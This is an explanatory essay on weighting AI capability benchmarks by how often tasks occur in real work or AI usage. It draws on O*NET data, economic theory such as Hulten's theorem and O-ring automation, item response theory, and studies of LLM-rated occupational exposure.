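# Weighting AI capability evaluations by how often tasks occur in real deployments

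## What it means to weight a test by how often tasks occur

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for an AI system, with a rule for scoring the results. Most benchmarks produce a single number, which depends on which tasks are included and how much each one counts. Frequency weighting makes each task count in proportion to how often it comes up, either in human work or in the use of AI systems. An alternative is to average over tasks that few people can do, such as olympiad problems or research mathematics.

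### How results become one score

Write p(t) for a system's success rate on task t, and w(t) for the weight of that task, meaning its share of the total score. Then

S = Σ w(t) × p(t)

where the sum runs over all the tasks and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest case p(t) is the fraction of attempts that succeed. Many tests give partial credit instead. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of long office tasks, checks each finished piece of work against about 20 requirements on average, and work that fails a basic usability check scores zero however much of the rest is right.

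A plain average over N tasks gives each task a weight of 1/N. Suppose a test has 80 contest mathematics problems and 20 tasks that require matching order forms to invoices. Model A solves 90% of the mathematics problems and 60% of the invoice tasks, while Model B solves 70% and 80%. Model A scores higher on the plain average, 84% to 72%. With 20 mathematics problems and 80 invoice tasks, the same Model B would score higher, 78% to 66%. The people who assembled the test therefore decided how much mathematics counts when they chose how many mathematics problems to include, and they gave every task they left out a weight of zero.

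Model rankings on real leaderboards also depend on which tasks are included. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) re-ranked 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, by averaging their scores over different combinations of those tasks. The order of the models varied widely.

Equal weighting also requires choosing what to weight equally, such as tasks or domains. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on business tasks, averages scores within each of six domains and then across the six. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement has 23, so each human resources task carries about 1.5% of the total weight and each procurement task about 0.7%. The paper's stated reason is that a system ready for production must be competent in every domain. That is a defensible view of what matters, but it doesn't account for how much of each kind of work there is. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026)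 similarly gives each of four computer-use tests a quarter of the total weight, regardless of how many tasks each contains.

Some designers weight tests by difficulty. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on running computing infrastructure, splits most tasks into several checks and weights each check by 1 minus its pass rate, plus 0.1. Weights therefore range from 0.1 for a check that every system passes to 1.1 for a check that none pass. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest can score about 0.53, compared with 0.875 if the checks were weighted equally. The pass rates measure how hard a check is for the AI systems tested, which is different from how hard it is for people.

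The method used to average scores can also give some tasks more weight than others. SWE-fficiency, a 498-task benchmark of how well coding agents make software run faster, combines its results with a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so it dominates the sum. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) finds that the ten worst tasks account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of that sum, depending on the submission. In a submission from Claude Opus 4.5, one task accounted for a third. Penalizing such failures heavily may be right, but a reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether a model did worse across the board or failed badly on a few tasks.

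One remedy is to publish several weightings of the same results. OmegaUse-OfficeVal, for example, reports a plain score, a time-weighted score and a price-weighted score.

### Two traditions of picking tasks

A hard-for-humans test consists of tasks that few people can do. One example is the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, on which AI companies have often reported scores. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are harder examples, extending to research mathematics and specialist questions in many fields. Miller and Tang (2025) object in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* that such tests prioritise abstract problem-solving, while people mostly want help with tasks such as writing, summarising and checking their work.

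The second tradition starts from what people ordinarily need done. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), for example, sets writing tasks from online retail. It scores each answer as a weighted sum of ability scores, using weights fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, but it weights every query equally. A work-sample benchmark, such as OpenAI's GDPval, takes its tasks from paid work or models them on it.

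A test that gives every query equal weight is frequency-weighted only if its queries appear in the same proportions as they do in real shops, so including everyday tasks is not enough. Many common tasks are also hard to do well, so frequency is not the opposite of difficulty.

### Three meanings of "how often"

Weighting by frequency gives each task t the weight w(t) = n(t) / Σ n(t), where n(t) is the number of times the task occurs. The difficulty lies in deciding what to count, for example when a bookkeeper reconciles a company's records with its bank statement.

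One could count how often people do a task at work, with or without AI. This depends on both the number of workers who do the task and how often each one does it. The count differs from time share, the fraction of a worker's time that a task takes. Suppose a bookkeeper does a two-minute check of an entry four times a day and spends two eight-hour days a month closing the books. In a month of 20 working days, the check occurs 80 times as often as the closing, but the closing takes six times as much total time.

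One could also count how often people now bring a task to an AI system. The evidence comes from usage logs, which record what people ask a system to do and are usually sorted into categories by another model. In a data set of about four million prompts to Anthropic's model Claude, Miller and Tang found that the 100 most frequent work tasks accounted for just over half of all prompts, and the top 500 for just under 80%. A test with these weights would mostly measure performance on a few hundred tasks, even if it contained many thousands.

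The third possibility is to count how often people would bring the task to an AI if the AI did it well. Logs don't show this, because what people ask an AI to do now depends on what it can do now. If a system keeps botching bank reconciliations, bookkeepers will stop asking for them. The task's share of the log then shrinks towards zero, so a test weighted by the log gives the failure almost no weight and overstates the system's ability.

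Some evidence suggests that use follows ability. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that multimedia rose from 2% of ChatGPT messages to just over 7% within a year, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image generation, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. A test weighted by the earlier usage data would have given multimedia less than a third of the weight it soon had in actual use.

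It is harder to say how much of this growth is new. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) looks at Nano Banana, Google's image model, and reports many uses that did not occur before the model became available in late 2025. One is making a photograph of yourself hugging your younger self, which needs a model that can keep a face the same from one image to the next. But the study cannot show which uses are new and which merely became much cheaper. Estimates of the third kind of frequency therefore involve much guessing. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, includes a guess that fast and reliable computer use will bring another rise in adoption, but makes no claim about how fast or reliable it must be.

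### O*NET and the unit of counting

All three counts need a list of tasks, which researchers usually take from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET describes work at several levels, from whole occupations to activities that many occupations share. The table shows the bookkeeper's bank reconciliation at each level, with numbers from release 31.0 of August 2026.

| Level | Entries | Example |
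|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 1,016 | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks |
| Task, specific to one occupation | 18,838 | Reconcile records of bank transactions |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Reconcile records of sales or other financial transactions |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Reconcile financial data |
| General work activity | 41 | Processing information |

A task can belong to several detailed activities, but the database's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* file places each detailed activity under one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity under one general activity. Researchers can use these shared levels to compare work across jobs. *Reconcile records of sales or other financial transactions*, a page in Singulariki, an online encyclopedia of work that uses the same data, lists 13 tasks from eight occupations under the bookkeeper's activity, including cashiers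 counting the money in their drawers.

The entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks. Some are narrow, like matching order forms with invoices. Another is "Perform general office duties, such as filing, answering telephones, and handling routine correspondence", which could easily have been listed as three tasks. A plain average over the list would give all that office work the same weight as matching invoices, so the way the list divides work into tasks partly determines the weights.

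Workers and occupational experts rate the tasks for importance, relevance and frequency, and a task can score high on one scale and low on another. Payroll scores 93 out of 100 for importance to bookkeepers, the second-highest score on the list, but is classed as "supplemental". The database's *Task Statements* documentation reserves the label "core" for tasks with a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance of at least 3 on the underlying scale. Payroll easily meets the importance threshold, so it must miss the relevance threshold because too few bookkeepers do it. Weighting by importance would raise payroll's weight, while weighting by frequency could lower it.

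The frequency scale is coarse. The *Task Categories* file has seven bands, from "Yearly or less" through "Daily" to "Hourly or more". Anyone who wants an actual n(t) has to assume how many times a year "More than weekly" means, and the top band has no upper limit. Handel (2016), in a review of the database's strengths and limits, found many of its survey questions vague or overly complex, though the answers correlate with wages in generally sensible ways. The data are good enough for a rough ordering of tasks but give little support to weights with two decimal places.

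### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Knowing that a task is common and that an AI system can do it is not enough to predict what will happen to the people who do it now. Exposure is a rating of whether AI could greatly speed up a task, or the tasks that make up a job. A typical criterion, from a survey of Danish workers that Miller and Tang describe, is whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needs, at equal quality. Adoption means that people actually use AI for the task. Displacement means that workers lose jobs, hours or pay because AI does what they used to do.

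In the bookkeeper's case, exposure ratings and usage data differ widely. Singulariki counts ten of the 13 reconciliation tasks as exposed, based on ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by OpenAI and academic researchers. Anthropic's usage data show AI being used for one of the 13. The logs cover only one company's products, and a bookkeeper whose accounting software already reconciles the accounts has no reason to ask a chatbot. A test weighted by those logs would still give almost no weight to an activity that occurs in eight occupations.

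Epoch AI found in its own polling that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task, and it expects more serious disruption of the labour market if that changes. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, try to get closer to actual use with a measure called observed exposure. It counts exposure only where usage logs show AI doing the task, and gives more weight to uses that automate work than to uses that assist a worker. They found that AI is used for only a fraction of what is feasible. They also found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but saw signs that hiring of younger workers had slowed in exposed occupations.

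Falling employment doesn't prove that AI is displacing workers either. The US had about 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks in 2024, and official projections show fewer by 2034, though employers will still hire to replace people who leave. The projections don't include a cause for the decline. In O*NET's survey, 48% of bookkeepers already called their job moderately or highly automated, and much of that automation is probably ordinary accounting software.

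Here, "disruption" means changes in jobs and pay. Exposure and adoption may help predict disruption, but they are not the same thing. "Risk" means severe or widespread harm. A single event can cause severe harm, as when someone uses an AI system to break into critical computer networks, while a small error can cause widespread harm by recurring across millions of ordinary uses. How often a task occurs is clearly relevant to widespread harm, but its relevance to severe harm is much less obvious. The question is therefore which weights make a benchmark score better predict disruption, which make it better predict risk, and whether one set of weights can do both.

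## The theory: what each choice of weights measures

Weighting the same evaluation results differently gives estimates of different quantities. These estimates can be far apart, as an invented example shows.

### Same results, different winners

Suppose an office sends an AI system 1,000 requests a month and has two models to choose from.

| Request | Number per 1,000 | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds | Value of one success |
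|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 900 | 95% | 99% | 1 |
| Spreadsheet reconciliation | 99 | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| Research proof | 1 | 90% | 10% | 5,000 |

A plain average gives each row a third of the weight, and Model A wins by 0.88 to 0.66. That is the success rate on a row picked at random from the table, which is of no use to anyone in the office. Frequency weighting gives the success rate on a request picked at random from the month's work:

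Model A: 0.900 × 0.95 + 0.099 × 0.80 + 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.94

Model B: 0.900 × 0.99 + 0.099 × 0.90 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.98

Now Model B wins. It fails on about 20 requests a month, while Model A fails on about 65.

An evaluation can also count value by multiplying each row's frequency by what a success is worth. Model A produces 855 + 792 + 4,500 = 6,147 units of value and Model B produces 891 + 891 + 500 = 2,282, so Model A again scores higher. The single proof accounts for 73% of the weight. Its value of 5,000 is made up, but the office doesn't need an exact figure, because Model A scores higher whenever a proof is worth more than about 169 emails. The same sum can also include severe harm by giving certain failures a large negative value.

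METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, and it groups similar tasks into families. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's data, treats the choice of weights as a choice of which distribution to average over, and compares three. A family of 100 tasks has 25 times the weight of a family of four if every task counts equally, and the same weight if every family does. METR's compromise is to weight each family by the square root of its size, which makes the ratio five to one. None of the three weightings uses information about how often people do the tasks.

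*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) combines how well AI systems suit an activity with how important the activity is to the job, and ranks researching, administration and data analysis highest. Replacing importance with hours per week gives more weight to the work that takes up most of people's time than to the work they consider most valuable. Weighting tasks by price can also change which model scores best. On *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, where the median task would cost about $5 to have done, the model with the best average score was not necessarily the one that did best on the economically important tasks.

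### The economic case for cost shares

Economists have a way of getting values from prices instead of making them up. It rests on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, state it for an economy of many producers:

Δ log TFP ≈ Σ λ(i) × Δ log A(i)

TFP is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs. A(i) is the productivity of producer i, and λ(i) is that producer's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry with sales worth 4% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, TFP rises by about 0.04%.

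Surprisingly, nothing else matters, not even who supplies whom. This is because the theorem assumes an efficient economy, where labour and capital are already used where they are worth most, so moving a little of either gains almost nothing. Only the direct effect remains. The industry gets 1% more output from the same inputs, and that extra output is worth 1% of its sales.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of the theorem to tasks. So long as AI works by saving costs on individual tasks, the formula becomes

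productivity gain ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

Suppose AI affects tasks that make up 5% of GDP and cuts their cost by 20%. The gain is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. If AI also cuts the cost of a rare, difficult task by 90%, and that task makes up 0.01% of GDP, it adds 0.009%. On this theory, the 20% saving on common work is worth more than 100 times as much as the 90% saving on the rare task.

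I think this is the best theoretical argument for weighting by ordinary work, but it supports weighting by cost, and the number of requests is a poor substitute for cost. Suppose wages are equal and, without AI, an email takes five minutes and a reconciliation takes an hour, so the office spends 75 hours a month on emails and 99 on reconciliations. If the proof would take a mathematician 40 hours, weighting by cost instead of requests raises its weight from 0.1% to 19%, and Model A wins 0.87 to 0.78. Model A wins whenever the proof would take longer than about 16 hours. Someone who accepts Acemoglu's argument could therefore still reject a test weighted by the number of requests in a usage log.

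Some valuable work also has a small cost share. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the formula covers automation but leaves out the channels that could matter most. It gives research as an example, arguing that productivity growth could double if more fields can make advances with computing-intensive deep learning. The theorem is also weakest for research, because it assumes that prices reflect value, and much of the benefit of research goes to people who never pay for it.

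That is a good reason to give research more weight than its cost share, but it doesn't establish how much more, or that contest problems are a good measure of research ability. A defender of cost shares can accept a separate term for research and still ask what justifies its size.

### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. The theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would reduce output equally, but losing a large part of the electricity supply would do much more damage than losing the same share of Walmart. When they accounted for the change in oil's sales share, their estimate of how much the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output rose from 0.23% to 0.61%.

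When industries depend on each other, by contrast, large improvements in one of them help less than its sales share suggests, because the others limit the benefit. Spending then shifts towards whatever has not improved. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, reduced US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. Similarly, if AI makes some tasks very cheap, their share of total cost falls, and a benchmark that still uses the old shares gives too much weight to work that is no longer a constraint.

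The same thing happens inside a single job. In Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, the qualities of a worker's tasks multiply:

output = q(1) × q(2) × … × q(n)

The name comes from the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. One task done very badly ruins the product, however well the others are done. The worker has a fixed number of hours, so when a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better.

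A post on Alex Imas's newsletter, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the model for a worker whose quality on each task is proportional to the time spent on it. Suppose the worker divides the day equally among five tasks, and a machine takes over one of them and does it as well as the worker did. The other four tasks each get 25% more time, so output rises to 1.25⁴ = 2.44 times its old level. Even a machine with 41% of the worker's old quality on that task would leave output unchanged.

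Output is 4.63 times the original with two tasks automated and 6.25 times with three, but automating a fourth lowers it to 5 times. With three automated, the worker does each of the two remaining tasks 2.5 times as well as at the start, and the machine can't match that. A fixed weight for each task can't represent how the same machine produces a large gain on one task and a loss on another, even though all five tasks initially took equal time.

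The numbers depend on the assumption that doubling the time doubles the quality, which is generous for most work, but the general point holds without it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that simply add up exposed tasks will overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that two occupations with the same average exposure can look quite different depending on whether the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks or spread across the job.

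Theorists disagree about the direction of these effects. In the example above, the first automated task brings a large gain. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, presents a model in which automating the first few tasks may bring almost no gain. In that model, doing one task keeps a worker good at related ones, so workers keep doing tasks that a machine could do until automation covers enough of the related tasks for them to stop doing the rest.

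Some evidence suggests that the arrangement of tasks matters in practice. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied AI applications that firms adopted between 2010 and 2023. An increase of one standard deviation in the average exposure of an occupation's tasks reduced the occupation's share of employment within the firm by about 14.5% over five years. A similar increase in the concentration of exposure in a few tasks raised that share by about 7.5%. Most of this period predates generative AI, so the effect sizes may not carry over. Since the average did predict employment share, I read the result as a reason to report a second number beside the weighted mean rather than drop the mean.

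### What "well enough at scale" requires

Many common tasks that are often called easy consist of a long series of steps, all of which have to go right. If the steps fail independently, the success rate for the whole task is the product of the success rates of the steps. Over 20 steps, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of tasks (0.99²⁰), and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% (0.95²⁰). A four-point difference on a test of single steps therefore becomes a more than twofold difference in the rate of completed tasks.

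Someone also has to find out whether the work succeeded. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build this into a model of how firms use AI. A worker hands an AI a chain of steps, checks only the final output and tries again if it is wrong. The expected time is

time per attempt ÷ (success rate of step 1 × success rate of step 2 × …)

Suppose that prompting the AI and checking its output takes ten minutes, and doing the whole job by hand takes 25. If the job has 20 steps and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time, the AI route takes about 12 minutes on average, including retries. At 95% it takes about 28 minutes, which is slower than working by hand, and at 90% it takes 82. The AI becomes worth using at about 95.5% per step. An improvement from 90% to 95% would look impressive on a benchmark but still leave the AI not worth using in this office, whereas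 one more percentage point would make it worth using.

The model assumes that the checker catches every error and that attempts are independent. Real failures probably cluster. If a confusing spreadsheet causes several steps to fail together, more jobs will finish without errors than the product of the steps' success rates implies, but retrying the failed jobs will help less.

In this model the difficulty of the steps adds up, so a chain of 20 easy steps can be as hard for an AI as one step that is 20 times as difficult as each of them. A test of everyday work can therefore be hard if it keeps the work in one piece. A benchmark that cuts the same work into 20 separate questions removes most of the difficulty.

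The position of a step in the sequence also matters, because each chain needs only one check. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand an AI the background research, slides and examples as one block and check the result once. A tutor needs similar things between exchanges with a student, and would have to stop and check each time. A firm might give an AI a step that a person does better, just to avoid another interruption. Using O*NET tasks and Anthropic's usage data, they found that AI carries out a smaller share of an occupation's steps when the exposed steps are more scattered, even at the same overall exposure. They used a language model to order each occupation's tasks, so their measure of scatter is rough.

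A high success rate can also leave most of the work undone. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), on automating reviews inside organisations, points out that success on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. Suppose 90 routine cases take five minutes each and ten exceptions take an hour each. An AI that handles all the routine cases and none of the exceptions has automated 90% of the cases but only 43% of the working time. Weighting by case frequency would score it at 90%, and weighting by time would lower that to 43% if the test includes the exceptions. Designers who want clean, checkable tasks have a reason to leave the exceptions out.

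### What hard tasks can tell apart

The usual argument for hard tests is about measurement, since a task that every leading model succeeds at doesn't help anyone choose between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed on the test. Matching human performance isn't enough, since models can reach that level and still differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that the index from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* rated 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

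Item response theory, which exam designers use to analyse test questions, makes the argument precise. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the simplest version, the Rasch model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, an item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. In the Rasch model, the information is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so one item that the model gets right half the time gives about as much information as 25 items that it gets right 99% of the time.

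This is a strong argument for items that are hard for the models under test, but a weaker one for items that are hard for people. An item can also be too hard, because one that a model fails 99% of the time provides as little information as one it passes 99% of the time.

Difficult items don't always separate models well. Some versions of the theory also measure an item's discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) measured discrimination for the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. High school government and psychology were among the subjects that separated models best. College mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics were relatively difficult and separated them worst. This result comes from one group of models on one test, and research mathematics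 might behave differently. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found MMLU questions on which some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than others. A wrong answer key would produce that pattern, and making the questions harder wouldn't correct the key.

Those who prefer representative tasks can reasonably reply that easy items still carry information if a test has enough of them. In the office example, the two models succeed at 95% and 99% of emails. Twenty emails would not separate them, but with 1,000, one model fails about 50 times and the other about ten, a clear and useful difference. The odds of success differ by a factor of five, as they would between models that scored 50% and 84% on a harder test. An easy item is useless for comparison only if every model gets it right every time, so a long test of common tasks can stay informative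 well after overall scores pass 90%.

Critics can also object to the goal of ranking models. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) argues that benchmarks emphasize differences between models more than the economic value their abilities will yield. Finding out which model is better is a separate problem from finding out how much work a model can do. If all the leading models can write a good email, an email-writing item is useless for ranking them but still very relevant to people who write emails for a living.

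The Rasch model also assumes that a single number describes each system's ability. If so, the more able model has the better chance on every item, and every weighting puts the models in the same order. Hard items are then just the most efficient way to find that order. Models A and B violate the assumption because one is better at proofs and the other at everything else, so their order depends on the weights. Epoch AI reports that real benchmark scores are highly correlated even across nominally different domains, which makes such reversals less likely but doesn't rule them out.

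A designer can choose a test's items and their weights on different grounds. A test can include 300 proofs, enough to measure skill at proofs precisely, and still give them 0.1% of a frequency-weighted score. Pollsters do the same when they interview extra members of a small group and then weight the answers down to the group's share of the population.

### Abilities that no log shows yet

Usage logs give too little weight to tasks that AI does badly, as in the earlier case of the botched bank reconciliations. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates the problem with a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres, which are safe, and eight metres, which sag. An engineer who lists the spans finds an average length of five metres. Someone who walks across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8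 metres. Gans argues that users similarly run into an AI's weak areas more than a list of its abilities suggests.

That assumes users can't see the weak areas. In the same example, a user who can see them crosses only the two-metre spans, so a log of that user's trips would make the bridge look excellent.

The effect on a benchmark can be large. Suppose people need 500 documents summarised and 500 trips booked, and an AI succeeds at 95% of the summaries and 30% of the bookings. Its success rate on all the work people need done is 63%. Users learn to bring it all of the summaries but only 20 of the bookings, so a test weighted by the usage log gives a score of 93%. If a new model then succeeds at 90% of bookings and still 95% of summaries, its success rate on the work people need done rises by 30 points, but its score under the old log's weights rises by only about two. The test's designers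 could easily overlook the improvement.

Current usage logs omit many tasks. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* notes that Anthropic's January 2026 index reported Claude usage for only 17.2% of tasks. The paper's own queries from real use covered 143 of O*NET's detailed work activities, or 6.9%, so its designers generated synthetic queries to cover more. A task may be missing from a log because AI does it poorly, but also because the log's users work in other occupations or because nobody has thought of trying it. Conversely, *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) warns that a task's presence in a log doesn't show that AI does it reliably, since people may be experimenting, asking for help with part of it, or supervising closely.

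Supporters of representative sampling can avoid much of the problem by counting human work instead of AI requests. People book trips whether or not an AI can do it, so the bookings in the example would keep their full weight. This count still misses work that nobody does now because it costs too much, and I don't see how any sampling method could reliably weight that work.

Epoch AI proposes betting on which abilities will open up new uses and testing those early. It cites ChatGPT, which took off once AI could hold a reasonably coherent conversation on almost any topic, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which took off once AI could make a reasonable attempt at almost any coding task. Its candidates for the future include computer use, hacking almost any vulnerable system, and talking a less skilled technician through the repair of a factory machine.

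Hacking is hard for people, so a test of tasks that are hard for humans might well detect it early. But most adults can hold a conversation and use a computer, so such a test might miss those abilities. The argument from new abilities is therefore a good reason to test what AI systems can't yet do, much of which is ordinary work that olympiad problems don't cover.

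## Ratings of which work tasks AI could speed up

A count of human work gives a task full weight even if AI can't do it, so researchers need another way to identify which tasks AI could change. Economists mostly use exposure ratings, which a person or a language model assigns based on a one-line description of each task.

### The 2023 rubric

The usual method comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the bookkeeper's exposure ratings. Raters put each task into one of four classes, based on whether a model's help could halve the time an average worker needs to do it at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped.

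| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A model doesn't halve the time, or it lowers the quality | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1 | A chatbot alone halves the time | Translating a text |
| E2 | A chatbot alone isn't enough, but software built on it could halve the time | Negotiating a contract |
| E3 | Halving the time also takes a system that handles images | Reading text from scanned pages |

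Eloundou and colleagues treat E3 as part of E2 in their analysis and turn the classes into a score called β:

β = share of tasks in E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks in E2 or E3

Each occupation's score is an average over its tasks, in which O*NET's core tasks count twice as much as its supplemental ones. In a job with four core tasks and two supplemental ones, each core task has a weight of 0.2 and each supplemental task 0.1. If one core task is E1, two other core tasks are E2 and the rest are E0, β is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Counting only E1 gives 0.2, and counting E2 in full gives 0.6.

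The three versions differ just as much across the whole economy. The human ratings average 0.15 across all tasks when only E1 counts, 0.31 with half credit for E2, and 0.47 with full credit. The study's best-known figures use half credit. With that weighting, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed.

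The score doesn't account for how often a worker does each task, except through the rough division into core and supplemental tasks. Eloundou and colleagues mention that barbers scored fairly high on exposure, presumably because a barber's paperwork counts as much as cutting hair if both are on the list. They tried weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings and found no significant change in their overall results, which supports the national averages but gives less support to the scores for individual occupations such as barbers.

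The raters knew more about language models than about the jobs. The authors labelled the activities that clearly needed physical work, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the rest. The raters mostly saw O*NET's detailed work activities without the occupations attached. A single label for "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, can't be right for both a casino cashier cashing cheques in person and an online merchant emailing confirmations.

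GPT-4 then rated every pair of occupation and task. It agreed with the human raters 81% of the time on whether a task belonged in E1, but random labels in the same proportions would agree about 75% of the time, because GPT-4 and the human raters each put only about 15% of tasks in E1. By these figures, GPT-4 also chose E1 for only about a third of the tasks that people had placed there. Agreement was better when E2 was included, with a correlation of 0.59 for β, and better again after averaging over whole occupations.

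### Two older indices

Researchers had been scoring occupations for several years before this. In *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (2017), Felten, Raj and Seamans set out a way to connect areas where AI was advancing with the abilities that jobs require. Their later index uses crowd workers' ratings of how closely AI applications relate to human abilities, and gives high scores to occupations that depend on the abilities most related to AI. They extended it to chatbots in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023).

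Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, used patents instead. The method scores an occupation's exposure to a technology by how much the text of its task descriptions overlaps with the text of patents for that technology. Before applying the method to AI, Webb tested it against historical outcomes for software and industrial robots, and found that employment and wages had fallen in the occupations with high scores.

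Unlike the two indexes, the 2023 rubric requires raters to estimate how much time AI would save on a task. This makes its scores easier to interpret but gives raters more to disagree about.

### Same rubric, different raters

The 2023 ratings are still widely used. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace their use in policy-related studies published up to 2026, and complain that these studies often leave out the limits stated in the original paper. Updating the scores looks simple, since current models can apply the same rubric cheaply.

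Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 to rate which work tasks AI could speed up. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of labels, and mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Swapping one rater for another changed a county-level labour market effect from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant. According to Lund and colleagues, the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix thinking with physical work. They were more consistent on purely physical or purely linguistic work.

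Even a single model's ratings can be unstable. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) found that increasing the randomness of a model's answers changed the label for more than 20% of tasks. When the model also received news and research passages about AI and a description of working conditions, less than 1.6% of labels changed.

Raters may disagree partly because the 2023 rubric asks them to imagine software that could exist, and they could easily imagine different things. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) instead has models rate how feasible it is for AI to learn a task through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Occupation scores from its main rater correlated at about 0.97 with those from two other models. However, a high correlation shows only that the raters agree. Models trained on much the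 same text could easily share the same mistakes about what a job involves.

### Seven models and 18,796 tasks

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) is the most thorough revision so far. It used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in a recent version of O*NET. Its rubric keeps the four classes but updates the imagined AI system to a 2026 agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. The agent can access only those internal company systems that the worker can open in a browser.

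Each model rated every task twice. One run gave it only the task, the occupation and the work activities. The other also supplied as many as five passages from a collection of about 53,000 news articles and research abstracts, and survey data on job characteristics such as the amount of face-to-face contact. In that run, the model also had to split the task into two to five parts and base the label on whichever part takes up most of the time. For example, a nursing task that mostly involves treating the patient can't be labeled exposed because of its paperwork.

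Mouchel and colleagues then combined the seven ratings in two ways. One was a plain average, and the other, which they call calibration, weighted the models so that the combined score fit observed use of Claude as closely as possible. To turn task scores into occupation scores, they weighted each task by its estimated share of time instead of just counting core tasks double.

The two changes had large effects on exposure scores. The mean task score was 0.35 in the 2023 ratings. With the new models, it was 0.47 without the added evidence and 0.31 with it. Calibration lowered the 0.31 to 0.26.

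Calibration here mostly favors the strictest rater. About 92% of the tasks had no recorded Claude use under the measure, so the best-fitting mixture of ratings is the one closest to zero. Alibaba's Qwen3, which gave the lowest ratings, received 51% of the weight, while two other models received none. Because AI could still help with tasks that have no recorded use, Mouchel and colleagues also publish the uncalibrated index and recommend it for describing what AI can do.

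Some occupations moved a long way between the 2023 ratings and the calibrated index:

| Occupation | 2023 ratings | Calibrated index |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
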